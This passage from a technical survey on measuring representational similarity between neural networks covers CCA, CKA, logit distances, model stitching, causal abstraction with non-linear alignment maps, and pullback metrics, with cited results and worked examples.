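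1. Choose a reference label y₀. The logarithm of the probability of y divided by that of y₀ equals f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. The probabilities agree, so this number is the same in both models.
3. Choose as many further labels as f(x) has dimensions. Let the columns of L be their differences g(y) − g(y₀), and let L′ be the matching matrix for the second model. Then f(x)L = f′(x)L′.
4. If L is invertible, f(x) = f′(x)L′L⁻¹, so a linear map relates the two representations.

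Step 4 requires label vectors that vary in every dimension of the activation space. The theorem also assumes that the activations do, which makes the linear map invertible. Together, these requirements form the diversity condition, which requires more labels than dimensions. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens easily has enough labels. A classifier with 512 neurons and ten classes does not, and most directions in its activation space have no effect on its readout.

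Where the theorem applies, any homeomorphism between the two last layers is linear on the activations they produce. Invariance to invertible linear maps is then enough for a similarity measure to give the two layers a perfect score, as CCA does. But the theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, and it requires identical outputs, which separately trained models almost never have.

### Similar outputs with dissimilar representations

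The conclusion can fail completely if the outputs are only almost identical. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* measures the difference between outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each label by its probability. Disagreement about very unlikely labels therefore adds little to it.

In one construction, the label vectors point in different directions around a circle, and the activation vectors for each label cluster around that label's direction. A second model has the same arrangement, except that the labels have swapped places and their clusters have moved with them. Both models choose the same label for every input but differ in which labels they rank second or third. As the label vectors get longer, both models assign more probability to the top label, so the probabilities that differ between them shrink. Increasing the length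 from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models' outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations never rose above 0.001.

Whether a homeomorphism relates these representations depends on the gaps between clusters. If there is a gap around each cluster, a continuous map can move every cluster to its new place. If the inputs for two neighbouring labels come arbitrarily close to a shared boundary, no continuous map can move their clusters apart. The paper's rotation of a single label's activations is not continuous for the same reason.

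Two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional activations arranged the classes differently. In one, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other, between cars and horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. The models' predictions were not nearly identical either, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Two dimensions also leave very little room for ten classes. On artificial data, wider networks learned more similar output distributions and representations.

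### A distance that does constrain representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replace the KL divergence with a distance between logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. The squared distance d² is the average squared difference between the two models' logit vectors, after centring each vector. An unlikely label now counts as much as a likely one. They prove that

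mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

where m is the number of dimensions of the activations and μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of their m main directions. With m = 10 and μ = 0.5, for example, a squared distance of 0.5 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9. If μ is tiny, the bound says almost nothing, because a small change in the logits could then alter a whole direction of the representation.

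The KL divergence also gives a bound if no label's probability ever falls below some value τ. In that case

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

but the factor in front is enormous in practice. If τ is 0.00001, it is about 53 million, so even a KL divergence of 0.001 would allow a squared logit distance of 53,000.

The difference matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to match the teacher's probabilities, using the KL divergence, and others to match its logits.

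| Data | Student matches | Accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 7 classes | probabilities | 0.999 | 0.58 |
| Artificial, 7 classes | logits | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | probabilities | 0.480 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | logits | 0.493 | 0.76 |

On a third data set, of bird images, a linear probe could predict features such as crest colour from the teacher's activations. For students that matched probabilities, the same kind of probe did little better than guessing among the 33 possible values. It did much better for students that matched logits, although these students named the birds somewhat less accurately.

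These results support using measures invariant to linear maps to compare the last layers of models with similar logits. They also show that similar accuracy, or even a small KL divergence, is no reason to expect a high similarity score. A low CCA score between two equally good models may reflect a real difference.

### Stretching changes how a network learns

Even where the weights can absorb every linear map, some researchers argue that similarity measures should be invariant to fewer maps. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* notes that Kornblith and colleagues defend invariance to orthogonal maps alone, partly because rotations do not affect gradient descent. Stretching the activations does affect it, and a linear readout is enough to show this.

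Let the readout compute Xw from the activation matrix X, and let r be the vector of errors on the training inputs. With squared error and learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes w by −ηXᵀr. The outputs therefore change by

−η XXᵀ r

Suppose we replace the activations X with XA and the outgoing weights w with A⁻¹w. The outputs are the same at first, but the next gradient step changes them by −η XAAᵀXᵀ r instead of −η XXᵀ r. These changes are equal for every r only if XAAᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, which holds for every orthogonal A. For example, if one neuron's activations double and its outgoing weight is halved, its contribution to the output changes four times as much in a single step.

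The similarity table XXᵀ, which linear CKA compares after centring, also controls how a linear readout learns. Along a principal direction of XXᵀ with eigenvalue λ, each gradient-descent step with learning rate η multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.5, ten steps reduce the error to 0.1% of its initial value if λ = 1, but only to 95% if λ = 0.01. Two layers with the same CCA subspace can therefore differ greatly in what a readout learns from them in the same number of steps. Uniform scaling has the same effect as changing the learning rate, which may be a reason for a similarity measure to ignore it too.

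The result depends on the training method. Adam, an optimiser used to train many large models, rescales the step for each weight separately, so even a rotation can change its behaviour. Applied strictly, the argument would then rule out invariance to rotations as well, leaving little more than invariance to permutations of the neurons.

Stretching can matter even without further training. If a neuron's activation becomes ten times smaller and its outgoing weight ten times larger, the output is the same, but a fixed amount of noise or a steering vector of fixed size added to the activation now has ten times the effect. The premise that only the current outputs matter therefore suits some comparisons, such as whether two finished models contain the same information, but not a study of how the models would respond to fine-tuning, noise or interventions.

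### What hard tasks imply for single neurons

A theorem in *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives another reason to consider a narrower invariance. If two networks solve the same task, and invertible affine maps relate their layers both before and after a set of ReLUs, then their individual neurons must match, up to rescaling, provided the task uses all of them. The task uses a neuron if some inputs switch it on, others switch it off, and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight.

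The proof relies on kinks, the inputs at which the next layer's values change slope because a neuron it uses switches on or off. An affine map can neither remove nor create a kink, so both networks must have kinks at the same inputs. A neuron in one network therefore matches one in the other that switches at the same inputs, which makes the two equal up to scale. An arbitrary rotation of the neurons would move the kinks. Affine maps may be the right invariance for one layer in isolation, but two successive layers together can determine the neurons' own axes.

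If the task uses only some of the neurons, the guarantee covers only the smallest number with which a network of that design could solve the task. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task requires 200, at least 20% of the neurons must match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions, in which many neurons must still roughly align when the affine fit has small errors.

They conclude that the choice of measure matters little for hard tasks, because networks that are similar by a loose measure will also be similar by a strict one. Theiss and colleagues reach nearly the opposite view because they study networks with more neurons than the function needs. The spare neurons allow the similarity table to change freely, even on harder tasks if the network grows with the difficulty. The two sets of theorems are consistent, since the first concerns only minimal networks. Which set better describes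 a large trained model depends on how many of its neurons the task requires, and nobody has measured that number for today's language models.

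## Letting the comparison search over non-linear maps

A researcher can search for a map between two layers and call the layers alike if one exists, instead of deciding in advance which coordinate changes to ignore. Regression, Procrustes and CCA do this with linear maps. If the search may use any invertible non-linear map, it nearly always succeeds, even when one of the networks is random, so success is weak evidence of similarity. It is more informative to measure how complicated the map has to be and whether it still works on new inputs.

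### Mutual information and maximal correlation

Two classical statistics ignore every invertible map by definition, so they need no search. The mutual information between two layers' activation vectors Z₁ and Z₂ is

I(Z₁; Z₂) = H(Z₁) + H(Z₂) − H(Z₁, Z₂)

where H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify a value. Renaming the values one to one changes none of these entropies, which is why every invertible map preserves mutual information.

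When both layers are deterministic and give each input its own activation vector, all three entropies equal the input's entropy. The constant value described earlier is therefore also the highest possible, and it is usually infinite if the inputs vary continuously.

Kornblith and colleagues rejected mutual information for this reason. In a fully invertible network, mutual information is the same for every pair of layers, so by this measure the first layer is as similar to the last as it is to itself. They also point out that a layer shares at least as much information with the input as with any other network's representation of that input. No other network's layer could therefore be more similar to a given layer than the raw input is. Adding noise to the activations would lower the mutual information, but its value would then depend on how far apart the activations are relative to the noise,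 so it would no longer be invariant.

The maximal correlation, which Alfréd Rényi studied in the 1950s, is the highest correlation between f(Z₁) and g(Z₂), where Z₁ and Z₂ are the activations of two layers and f and g can be any functions that map an activation vector to a number. A one-to-one change of coordinates in either layer leaves it unchanged, because f or g can include the inverse. The maximal correlation is 0 only if the two layers are statistically independent.

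Maximal correlation reaches its ceiling of 1 even more easily than mutual information reaches its own, because the layers only need to both preserve one distinction between inputs. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, A, B, C and D, and one layer merges A and B while the other merges C and D. A function f of the first layer and a function g of the second can both output 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D. Since f and g agree on every input, the maximal correlation is 1, although the mutual information is only 1 bit out of a possible 2.

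### Kernel CCA

Kernel CCA estimates a similar quantity from a sample. It looks for correlated functions of the activations instead of correlated weighted sums, and the kernel determines which functions are available. With a Gaussian kernel and n different activation vectors in each layer, each layer's kernel matrix is invertible, so for any n values we choose, one available function produces them from X and another produces them from Y. If the values are not all equal, the correlation between the two functions is 1. Since we can choose any such values, every canonical correlation is 1, even if we shuffle the rows of Y. Ordinary CCA fails in the same way when both layers have as many neurons as there are inputs, and the kernel in effect gives them that many.

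Researchers therefore add a penalty on large functions. Suppose the penalty has strength κ, and some list of values is an eigenvector of both centred kernel tables, with eigenvalues λ and μ. Its squared correlation then falls from 1 to

λμ / ((λ + κ)(μ + κ))

In the four-point square, the eigenvectors are the two coordinates and their product. With a bandwidth of 1.70, the coordinates each have eigenvalue 0.75 and the product has 0.25. The twist that swaps two corners exchanges the second coordinate and the product. The table gives the sum of the three squared correlations between the original and twisted activations, divided by the same sum for identical layers.

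| Penalty κ | Score for the twist (identical: 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.87 |
| very large | 0.79 |

The last value is the RBF CKA at this bandwidth. Kornblith and colleagues found a similar pattern for linear measures, where a penalised version of CCA, suitably normalised, interpolates between CCA, linear regression and linear CKA. In each case, the penalty makes the score informative by reducing its invariance.

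### Counting only usable information

Mutual information counts everything that any reader could extract from the activations, however elaborate the reader. Xu and colleagues proposed a more limited quantity in 2020, called usable information, which counts only what a chosen family V of readers can extract. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use it to compare networks. Let H_V(Y | Z) be the lowest average prediction loss that any reader in V achieves when it predicts a label Y from activations Z, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest loss without the activations. The usable information is

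I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Before the twist, linear readers can extract 1 bit about the label that separates A and C from B and D in the square. After the twist, the label follows an exclusive-or pattern, so linear readers can extract nothing, while quadratic readers can still extract the full bit. The mutual information with the label is 1 bit throughout. A further layer that undid the twist would raise the linearly usable information back to 1 bit, although no layer can increase the mutual information.

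If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. So the choice of readers determines which homeomorphisms the comparison ignores.

### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching applies the same idea to a pair of networks. It runs the first network up to some layer, passes the activations through a trainable map called a stitcher, and feeds the result into the remaining layers of the second network. Training changes only the stitcher.

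Almudévar and Ortega prove that the loss of the stitched network measures usable information. If the readers in V consist of the second network's remaining layers, either alone or after a stitcher, then

I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, loss with the best stitcher − second network's own loss)

The left-hand side is the information about Y that these readers can get from Z₂ beyond what they can get from Z₁. For example, if the second network's loss is 0.30 and the best stitched network's loss is 0.45, the second layer contains 0.15 units of usable information that no available stitcher could extract from the first.

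A successful stitcher in one direction is not enough to show that two layers are equivalent. Between consecutive layers of one network, the network's own computation is a perfect forward stitcher, but there may be no perfect stitcher in the other direction because the later layer may have discarded information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore divide the stitched network's accuracy by the receiving network's own accuracy in each direction, and take the lower ratio as the similarity.

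They also define a score that needs no task. It is the share of variance in one layer's activations that the best map from the other layer can predict, again taking the lower of the two directions. This score cannot fall when the family of maps grows, because the best map from the smaller family is still available.

The experiments covered 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. Affine maps always scored at least as high as orthogonal maps with scaling, which always scored at least as high as orthogonal maps alone. In fully connected networks, the scores for orthogonal maps with scaling closely tracked CKA (R² = 0.94) and RSA (0.91), but tracked SVCCA less closely (0.65). When two layers could each predict nearly all of the other's variance, stitching them almost always preserved accuracy. Many pairs with low scores could also be stitched well, because a task depends on only part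 of what a layer represents.

All three families of maps in these experiments are affine. If arbitrary continuous maps were allowed, any two layers that keep the sampled inputs distinct could predict each other perfectly, so the score would be meaningless.

A powerful stitcher can also succeed without reproducing the second layer's activations. It can compute the label from the first layer's activations, then output any activation vector that the second network maps to that label. The stitched network would then be accurate because the stitcher had done the classification.

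### Testing an algorithm by intervention

Causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm and adds a stricter test by changing a value halfway through the computation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows that a powerful enough map can pass this test too.

One of its tasks is to say whether the statements "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" are both true or both false. An obvious algorithm checks each equality, then compares the two results. Suppose the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is no. If we change the result of the first check to "not equal" and let the algorithm continue, the answer becomes yes. If a network implements this algorithm, part of its activations should hold the result of the first check, and changing that part should change the network's answer in the same way.

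That part may not be a set of neurons, so researchers look for it with an alignment map φ, a one-to-one map from the layer's activations to new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to the algorithm's variable and test the assignment as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and apply φ to both activation vectors.
2. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source vector into the base vector.
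3. Apply φ⁻¹ to the result and run the remaining layers.

Intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's after the corresponding change. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains φ to raise this accuracy. It originally used orthogonal maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear.

If the alignment map φ can be any bijection, the verdict is invariant under every bijection of the activations. If we replace the activations h with f(h) and let the later layers undo f, φ ∘ f⁻¹ gives the same coordinates for f(h) as φ gave for h. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states more generally that an abstraction carries over to a model reparametrised by a bijection. It adds that an exact match under interventions does not determine where in the network each of the algorithm's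 variables is represented.

Even a simple bijection can erase the difference between two algorithms. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with a task of the same form, using single bits for x₁ to x₄. One circuit computes both equalities and then compares them. The other computes the first equality, d₁, and the final answer, d₂, directly from the inputs. If we replace d₂ with a new variable that indicates whether d₁ and d₂ are equal, the new variable is the second equality. The replacement loses no information, since d₁ and the new variable determine d₂. After this change of variables, the second circuit is the same as the first.

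### Why any algorithm fits

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that a suitable alignment map exists under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a finite or infinite list, as texts and digital images do.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- From every layer, each possible output is reachable: some activation vector makes it the network's clear first choice.
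- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map that gives 100% intervention accuracy. The interventions must use only values that arise from actual inputs, as they usually do in practice. The second assumption is realistic for language models, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved that standard transformers almost surely give different prompts different representations.

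The proof builds φ layer by layer. In a layer that holds one of the variables, the construction is:

1. Since the inputs form a list, so do all the activation vectors that can reach this layer, with or without earlier interventions.
2. Give each listed vector new coordinates so that no two vectors agree in any single coordinate. Every coordinate then identifies the whole vector, and so the value of every variable.
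3. An intervention combines coordinates from different runs. Most combinations correspond to no listed vector, but each one determines the variables' new values and therefore the output that the algorithm would give.
4. By the third assumption and the network's continuity, a whole region of activation vectors leads to that output. Let φ⁻¹ send the combination to an unused vector in that region.
5. Extend φ to the rest of the space as a bijection.

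The resulting map is a giant lookup table that contains the right answer to every intervention. The later layers only turn that answer into an output.

The theorem gives a bijection that may not be a homeomorphism, because step 2 can send neighbouring activation vectors far apart. With finitely many inputs, a homeomorphism can replace it, because the construction moves only finitely many points and a homeomorphism can always do this in two or more dimensions. The spare neuron guarantees the second dimension. With infinitely many inputs, the activations may accumulate in a way that rules out a continuous map.

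### Homeomorphisms that align random networks

The experiments in the same paper used homeomorphisms. Their non-linear alignment maps were reversible networks, which split an activation vector into two halves, a and b, and apply

a′ = a + F(b), b′ = b + G(a′)

where F and G are small neural networks. Each step is a shear and therefore a homeomorphism, and stacking many layers of them makes the map more flexible.

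On the equality task, the network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate. With orthogonal alignment maps, intervention accuracy for the two equalities dropped sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer represents them there. With reversible networks as the maps, intervention accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% intervention accuracy on a network with random weights, which cannot do the task.

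Another experiment trained networks to use a known algorithm. The task was to decide whether x₃ equals x₄ and at least one of the other two pairs is also equal. One algorithm combines the middle equality with each of the others, then checks whether either combination holds. The other checks whether either outer pair is equal, then combines the result with the middle equality. When the maps were orthogonal, the true algorithm scored about 100% in the layer where training had imposed it, while the wrong one scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. When the maps were reversible networks, which are more flexible, the gap almost disappeared, so the scores no longer showed which algorithm the network had been trained to use.

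The language-model experiments used prompts such as "Anna and Ben went to the market. Ben gave a pear to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The algorithm's only variable records whether the names in the completed text come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Reversible networks reached 100% intervention accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models of all four sizes tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. They also succeeded on trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task, though with somewhat lower accuracy than before training.

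For one algorithm in the equality task, intervention accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance level, with every kind of map. This algorithm copies x₁ into its variable and computes everything else in one step. A reversible network trained on 1.28 million examples never exceeded 55% even on those examples, but with only 1,000 training examples it reached over 99% on them. The activations still contained the information about x₁, since all 1.28 million inputs had different activations. But the network under study had squeezed together inputs with the same two equality results. The closest such pair was about 0.085 apart at the input and 0.0003 apart in the third layer, compared with 0.015 for the closest pair with different equality results. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but training may not find it, because the map would have to pull apart a huge number of nearly identical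 activations and these reversible networks probably lacked the capacity.

### Keeping the maps linear

An obvious reply is to allow only linear alignment maps, to which the theorem doesn't apply. The results then look more sensible. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of orthogonal maps rose with the model's performance on the task and approached 100% only at the end of training.

A method restricted to linear maps assumes that the network encodes variables linearly, and it cannot test that assumption. If a network encodes a variable non-linearly, an orthogonal map may miss it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* advises using linear maps when there is independent reason to think the features of interest are linear. It also reports cases in which a linear map's intervention accuracy exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of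 the task themselves.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specific failure. Suppose a language model uses the grammatical number of a sentence's subject to choose between "is" and "are". If we add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing weights, that neuron cannot affect anything. A linear alignment map can still make gender appear to control the verb.

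Let g be the new neuron's activation (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman"), and let n be the activation along the direction that controls the verb (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). The map changes the coordinates to p = g and q = n − g. The sentence about a man has p = −1 and q = 0. Copying p = 1 from a sentence about a woman while keeping q = 0 gives n = q + p = 1, so the model writes "are". The intervention changed the verb only because the map combined two unrelated directions in q.

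Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, and trained models often contain both without anyone adding a neuron. Sutter and colleagues found such features in pretrained models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

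Wu and colleagues defended causal abstraction against an earlier example of this type by arguing that an intervention may legitimately use directions that normally have no effect on the output. That defence is less convincing here, because the model does use the direction that steers the output, and the map assigns that direction to a different concept. High intervention accuracy is therefore necessary to show that a network uses a feature, but it is not sufficient, even with linear maps.

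### Charging for complexity

A second reply is to allow non-linear maps but penalize them for complexity. This is attractive because, in the language-model results, simpler maps succeed only as training progresses. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model begins to learn the name task at around training step 3,000.

| Alignment map | Intervention accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal | approaches 100% only at the end |
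| Reversible, 1 or 2 layers | reaches 100% later in training |
| Reversible, 4 layers | near 100% for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible, 8 layers | near 100% throughout, even before training |

Comparing the accuracy of all the maps shows that training makes the variable much easier to recover. The eight-layer map alone would not show this, because it is equally accurate on the random and the trained model.

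Turning this curve into a single score requires deciding how heavily to penalise complexity, and nobody has found a principled way to do that. Researchers who study probes faced the same problem. Some compared a probe's accuracy with its ability to memorise arbitrary labels, some reported accuracy and complexity side by side, and others measured how many bits it takes to describe the labels using the probe. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, these proposals never settled the debate.

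Any penalty on a map's complexity also depends on the type of map. A cubic distortion of each neuron is simple for a family of polynomials but may need several layers of a reversible network with ReLUs. Penalizing complexity also makes the measure no longer invariant under homeomorphisms. If a homeomorphism f distorts the activations, the alignment map changes from φ to φ ∘ f⁻¹, which can have a much larger penalty.

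*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead requires, in its definition of a representation, linear maps that never make a vector longer, so they can't turn a faint trace in the activations into a strong signal. The paper notes that a network and an algorithm can still have several valid alignments.

### Demanding success on new inputs

A third reply is to require that the alignment map generalise, since a lookup table should fail on inputs it does not contain. An ordinary test on unseen examples is not strict enough, because the random Pythia models reached 100% on sentences outside the training set and the random equality network exceeded 80% on new inputs.

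The Pythia result changed when the test sentences also used different names. Even the complex maps no longer worked for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the reversible network still scored 100% and the orthogonal map scored reasonably high. This is the clearest evidence that a non-linear search can distinguish a network that has learned a task from one that has not. However, it comes from one task and one model size, and the researcher had to choose which kind of novelty to test.

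Geiger and colleagues give a philosophical reason for the same demand. Philosophers once proposed that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping matches the system's states to the computation's. Critics showed that such mappings are far too easy to find, so defenders also required the causal relations between parts to match. Alignment maps raise the problem again, because a flexible enough map can define the parts so that their causal relations match. Geiger and colleagues argue that the most productive way to study these questions is through generalisation and prediction. An algorithm explains a network's behaviour if it helps to predict what the network will do in untested cases, and a map fitted to known cases may not help with that.

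A parasite feature might also pass this test. A direction in the activations that separates "man" from "woman" may also separate "king" from "queen", so the false link between gender and the verb could hold for nouns that were not in the map's training data.

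## Comparing activations together with a readout or a dynamics

A measure that uses only activation matrices and is invariant under every homeomorphism must be constant, because a homeomorphism can move the recorded points anywhere. This argument no longer applies if the comparison includes something that must change along with the activations. That could be the map from activations to outputs or, in networks whose activations evolve over time, the rule for how they evolve.

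### Pullback metrics

A pullback metric measures lengths in one space by the lengths they acquire after a map into another. Suppose a representation φ turns inputs with m coordinates into activation vectors. Close to an input p, φ is almost linear, and its Jacobian J(p) describes it. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each neuron's activation with respect to each input coordinate. A small input step v changes the activations by about Jv, which has squared length vᵀJᵀJv. The pullback metric is therefore the m × m matrix

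G(p) = J(p)ᵀJ(p)

and the length of a longer path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino give an example in which the inputs are pairs (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between −1 and 1. One network maps them to a flat sheet, (kπx₁, x₂, 0), and the other rolls the same sheet into a cylinder, (cos kπx₁, sin kπx₁, x₂). In both cases, G is the diagonal matrix with entries k²π² and 1, so every path along the sheet has the same length in both networks. The Procrustes distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is √(1 − 4/(k²π² + 1)). This is 0.79 when the sheet wraps around once and 0.99 when it wraps around five times. (A sheet that wraps around more than once overlaps itself, which a Swiss roll would avoid.)

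### Metric similarity analysis

Metric similarity analysis (MSA) compares two networks by their pullback metrics:

1. At an input p, compute the pullback metrics G₁ and G₂ of the two networks.
2. Solve G₁v = λG₂v. For each solution, the first network stretches the step v by √λ times as much as the second does.
3. Compute d(p) = 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max), which is 0 if the ratio of stretching is the same in every direction.
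4. Average d(p) over the set of inputs.

√(λ_max/λ_min) is the distortion of the map from one layer to the other near p. MSA therefore averages local distortion, which makes it less fragile than a score based only on the most stretched pair of inputs and the least stretched pair.

Besides rotations of the activations and changes of input coordinates, MSA is invariant to uniform scaling, even when the scaling factor varies from input to input. Such a factor multiplies every λ at p by the same number. Because of this invariance, the distance is always 0 when the inputs vary in only one dimension, since there is then only one λ. MSA therefore can't compare the curves that language models use for years or character counts, for example.

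MSA is not invariant under general homeomorphisms of the activations. If two neurons' activations are the two input coordinates, doubling one neuron's activation gives a distance of 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 from the original. Cubing both activations multiplies small steps by 3x₁² in one direction and 3x₂² in the other. The ratio of the smaller factor to the larger averages 1/3 over the input square, so the distance is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

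Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino tested MSA on networks with one hidden tanh layer that sorted points in a square into classes. Networks that start from small random weights learn features of the task (rich learning), while those that start from large weights stay close to their starting point (lazy learning). The hidden activations of the two kinds looked alike in a plot of their principal components, and their Procrustes similarity was nearly perfect. Their MSA similarity was low compared with that between networks of the same kind trained from different seeds. The rich networks had stretched the square near the class boundaries and concentrated points at the class centres. When networks could also differ in the number of classes and the seed, MSA similarity fell steadily as the number of differences grew, but RSA and CCA similarity did not.

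These were small networks with a known two-dimensional input, so the result shows that MSA can detect a difference that Procrustes misses, but not that MSA tracks function better in general. MSA can also be oversensitive. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino construct a representation that differs from a flat sheet only by ripples of height ε. As ε shrinks, the Procrustes distance goes to 0, but the ripples become so steep that the MSA distance goes to 1. Two networks must therefore have similar slopes as well as similar activations to be close under MSA.

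They also relate MSA to CKA with a Gaussian kernel. If the sample becomes dense enough as the kernel narrows, the CKA score approaches a value that depends on the two pullback metrics, rather than 1. However, this limit loses information about direction. With the same kernel width for both networks, it is 0.8 whether the second network doubles all distances or doubles them along one axis and halves them along the other. The MSA distances in these cases are 0 and 0.75, respectively.

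MSA requires the network itself, or a fitted model of it, because a table of activations contains no derivatives. It also requires a description of the inputs as a low-dimensional set. For photographs or text, researchers have to choose a low-dimensional subset, such as the blends of four prompts that Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino used for an image generator.

### Distances measured through the later layers

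MSA pulls lengths back from the activations to the inputs, but pulling them back from the outputs to the activations gives a much larger invariance. Let D be the later layers, which turn an activation vector z into an output, and let J_D be the Jacobian of D. The pullback metric at z is J_D(z)ᵀJ_D(z). The distance between two activation vectors is the length of the shortest path between them, where a path's length is the total distance the output moves along it.

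If a diffeomorphism h changes the activations and the later layers absorb its inverse, the map D from activations to outputs becomes D ∘ h⁻¹. A path γ between two activation vectors becomes h ∘ γ, but the outputs along it stay the same, so its length, measured in the outputs, is unchanged. Since h pairs each old path with a new one, the shortest distance also stays the same. For example, suppose a single neuron has activations 0, 1 and 2, and its output is the activation itself. Cubing changes the activations to 0, 1 and 8, but the new readout takes the cube root, so neighbouring inputs are still at distance 1.

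The formula with Jacobians fails at 0 in this example because the cube root has no derivative there. But we can define the length of an output path without derivatives, by cutting the path into short pieces and adding up the distances between their ends. With that definition, the distance is invariant under every homeomorphism.

One limitation is that changes in the activations that do not affect the output have length zero. For instance, if the output depends only on u, the activation vectors (u, v) = (1, 0) and (1, 5) are at distance 0. Another limitation arises if paths must stay within the set of activations that real inputs produce. At any layer that keeps a compact set of inputs distinct, each path of activations corresponds to a path of inputs, and the outputs along it are the whole network's outputs for those inputs. The distance between two inputs is then the same at every such layer,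 including those of any other network that computes the same function, so the distances compare functions rather than representations. Allowing paths through other activation vectors makes the distances differ between layers again, but they then depend on how the later layers respond to activations that they never normally receive.

### Retraining a generative model

The invariance is more clearly useful for generative models, whose hidden variables have arbitrary coordinates. A decoder turns a vector of these variables into an observation, such as an image. Training the same model twice typically produces different coordinates, but *Identifying latent distances with Finslerian geometry* (2022) had already noted that shortest paths between the same points should still have the same length in both runs.

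In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) considered smooth decoders that never produce the same observation from two hidden vectors and never flatten a direction. They proved that if two such decoders, f_a and f_b, fit the same data distribution and produce the same set of observations, then f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a is a diffeomorphism between their hidden spaces. This map preserves all lengths, angles and volumes measured through the decoders. They also proved that straight-line distances in the hidden space can be guaranteed to stay the same only if the set of observations has no curvature.

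A distance that equals 1 for any two different points is also invariant, but it gives almost no information. Without the decoder, it is the only invariant distance up to scale in two or more dimensions, because a diffeomorphism can move any pair of distinct points to any other such pair.

To test the theory, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. They did this for handwritten digits, with a decoder that met all the conditions, and for photographs of faces, with a decoder that might not keep hidden vectors distinct. In both cases, distances through the decoder varied less between runs, relative to their size, than straight-line distances did. The difference was about 9 times its standard error for the digits and 22 times for the faces. The distances still varied, as expected, because separately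 trained models do not fit exactly the same distribution.

Computing each distance requires solving an optimisation problem, and the results depend on how one measures differences between observations. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that this may replace one difficult choice with another, but argue that most data come with units of measurement that make the new choice easier.

### Locating inputs by their distances to anchors

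Yu, Inal and colleagues use such distances to match separate networks in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025). They choose some inputs as anchors and describe every other input by its distances to the anchors. An earlier method by Moschella and colleagues did the same with cosine similarities, which change under most linear maps.

Yu and colleagues avoid searching for the shortest path by measuring the output length of the straight line between two activation vectors. For an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, this approximation ranked pairs of images almost exactly as the true shortest paths did, with a correlation of at least 0.99. But a non-linear change of coordinates turns straight lines into curves, so the approximate distance is exactly invariant only under affine maps.

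The method matched images almost perfectly between autoencoders trained from different seeds, using a few anchors. For large pretrained vision models, Yu and colleagues trained two new readouts on the frozen activations and measured distances through them. One was a classifier, and the other learned to tell individual training images apart. The retrieval score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, so it is 1 when the correct image always comes first. The accuracy is for a classifier trained on one model's distances and applied to another's.

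| Comparison with anchors | CIFAR-10, retrieval | CIFAR-10, accuracy | ImageNet, retrieval | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.129 | 0.907 | 0.221 | 0.549 |
| Distance through a classifier | 0.047 | 0.955 | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Distance through an image identifier | 0.387 | 0.915 | 0.566 | 0.479 |

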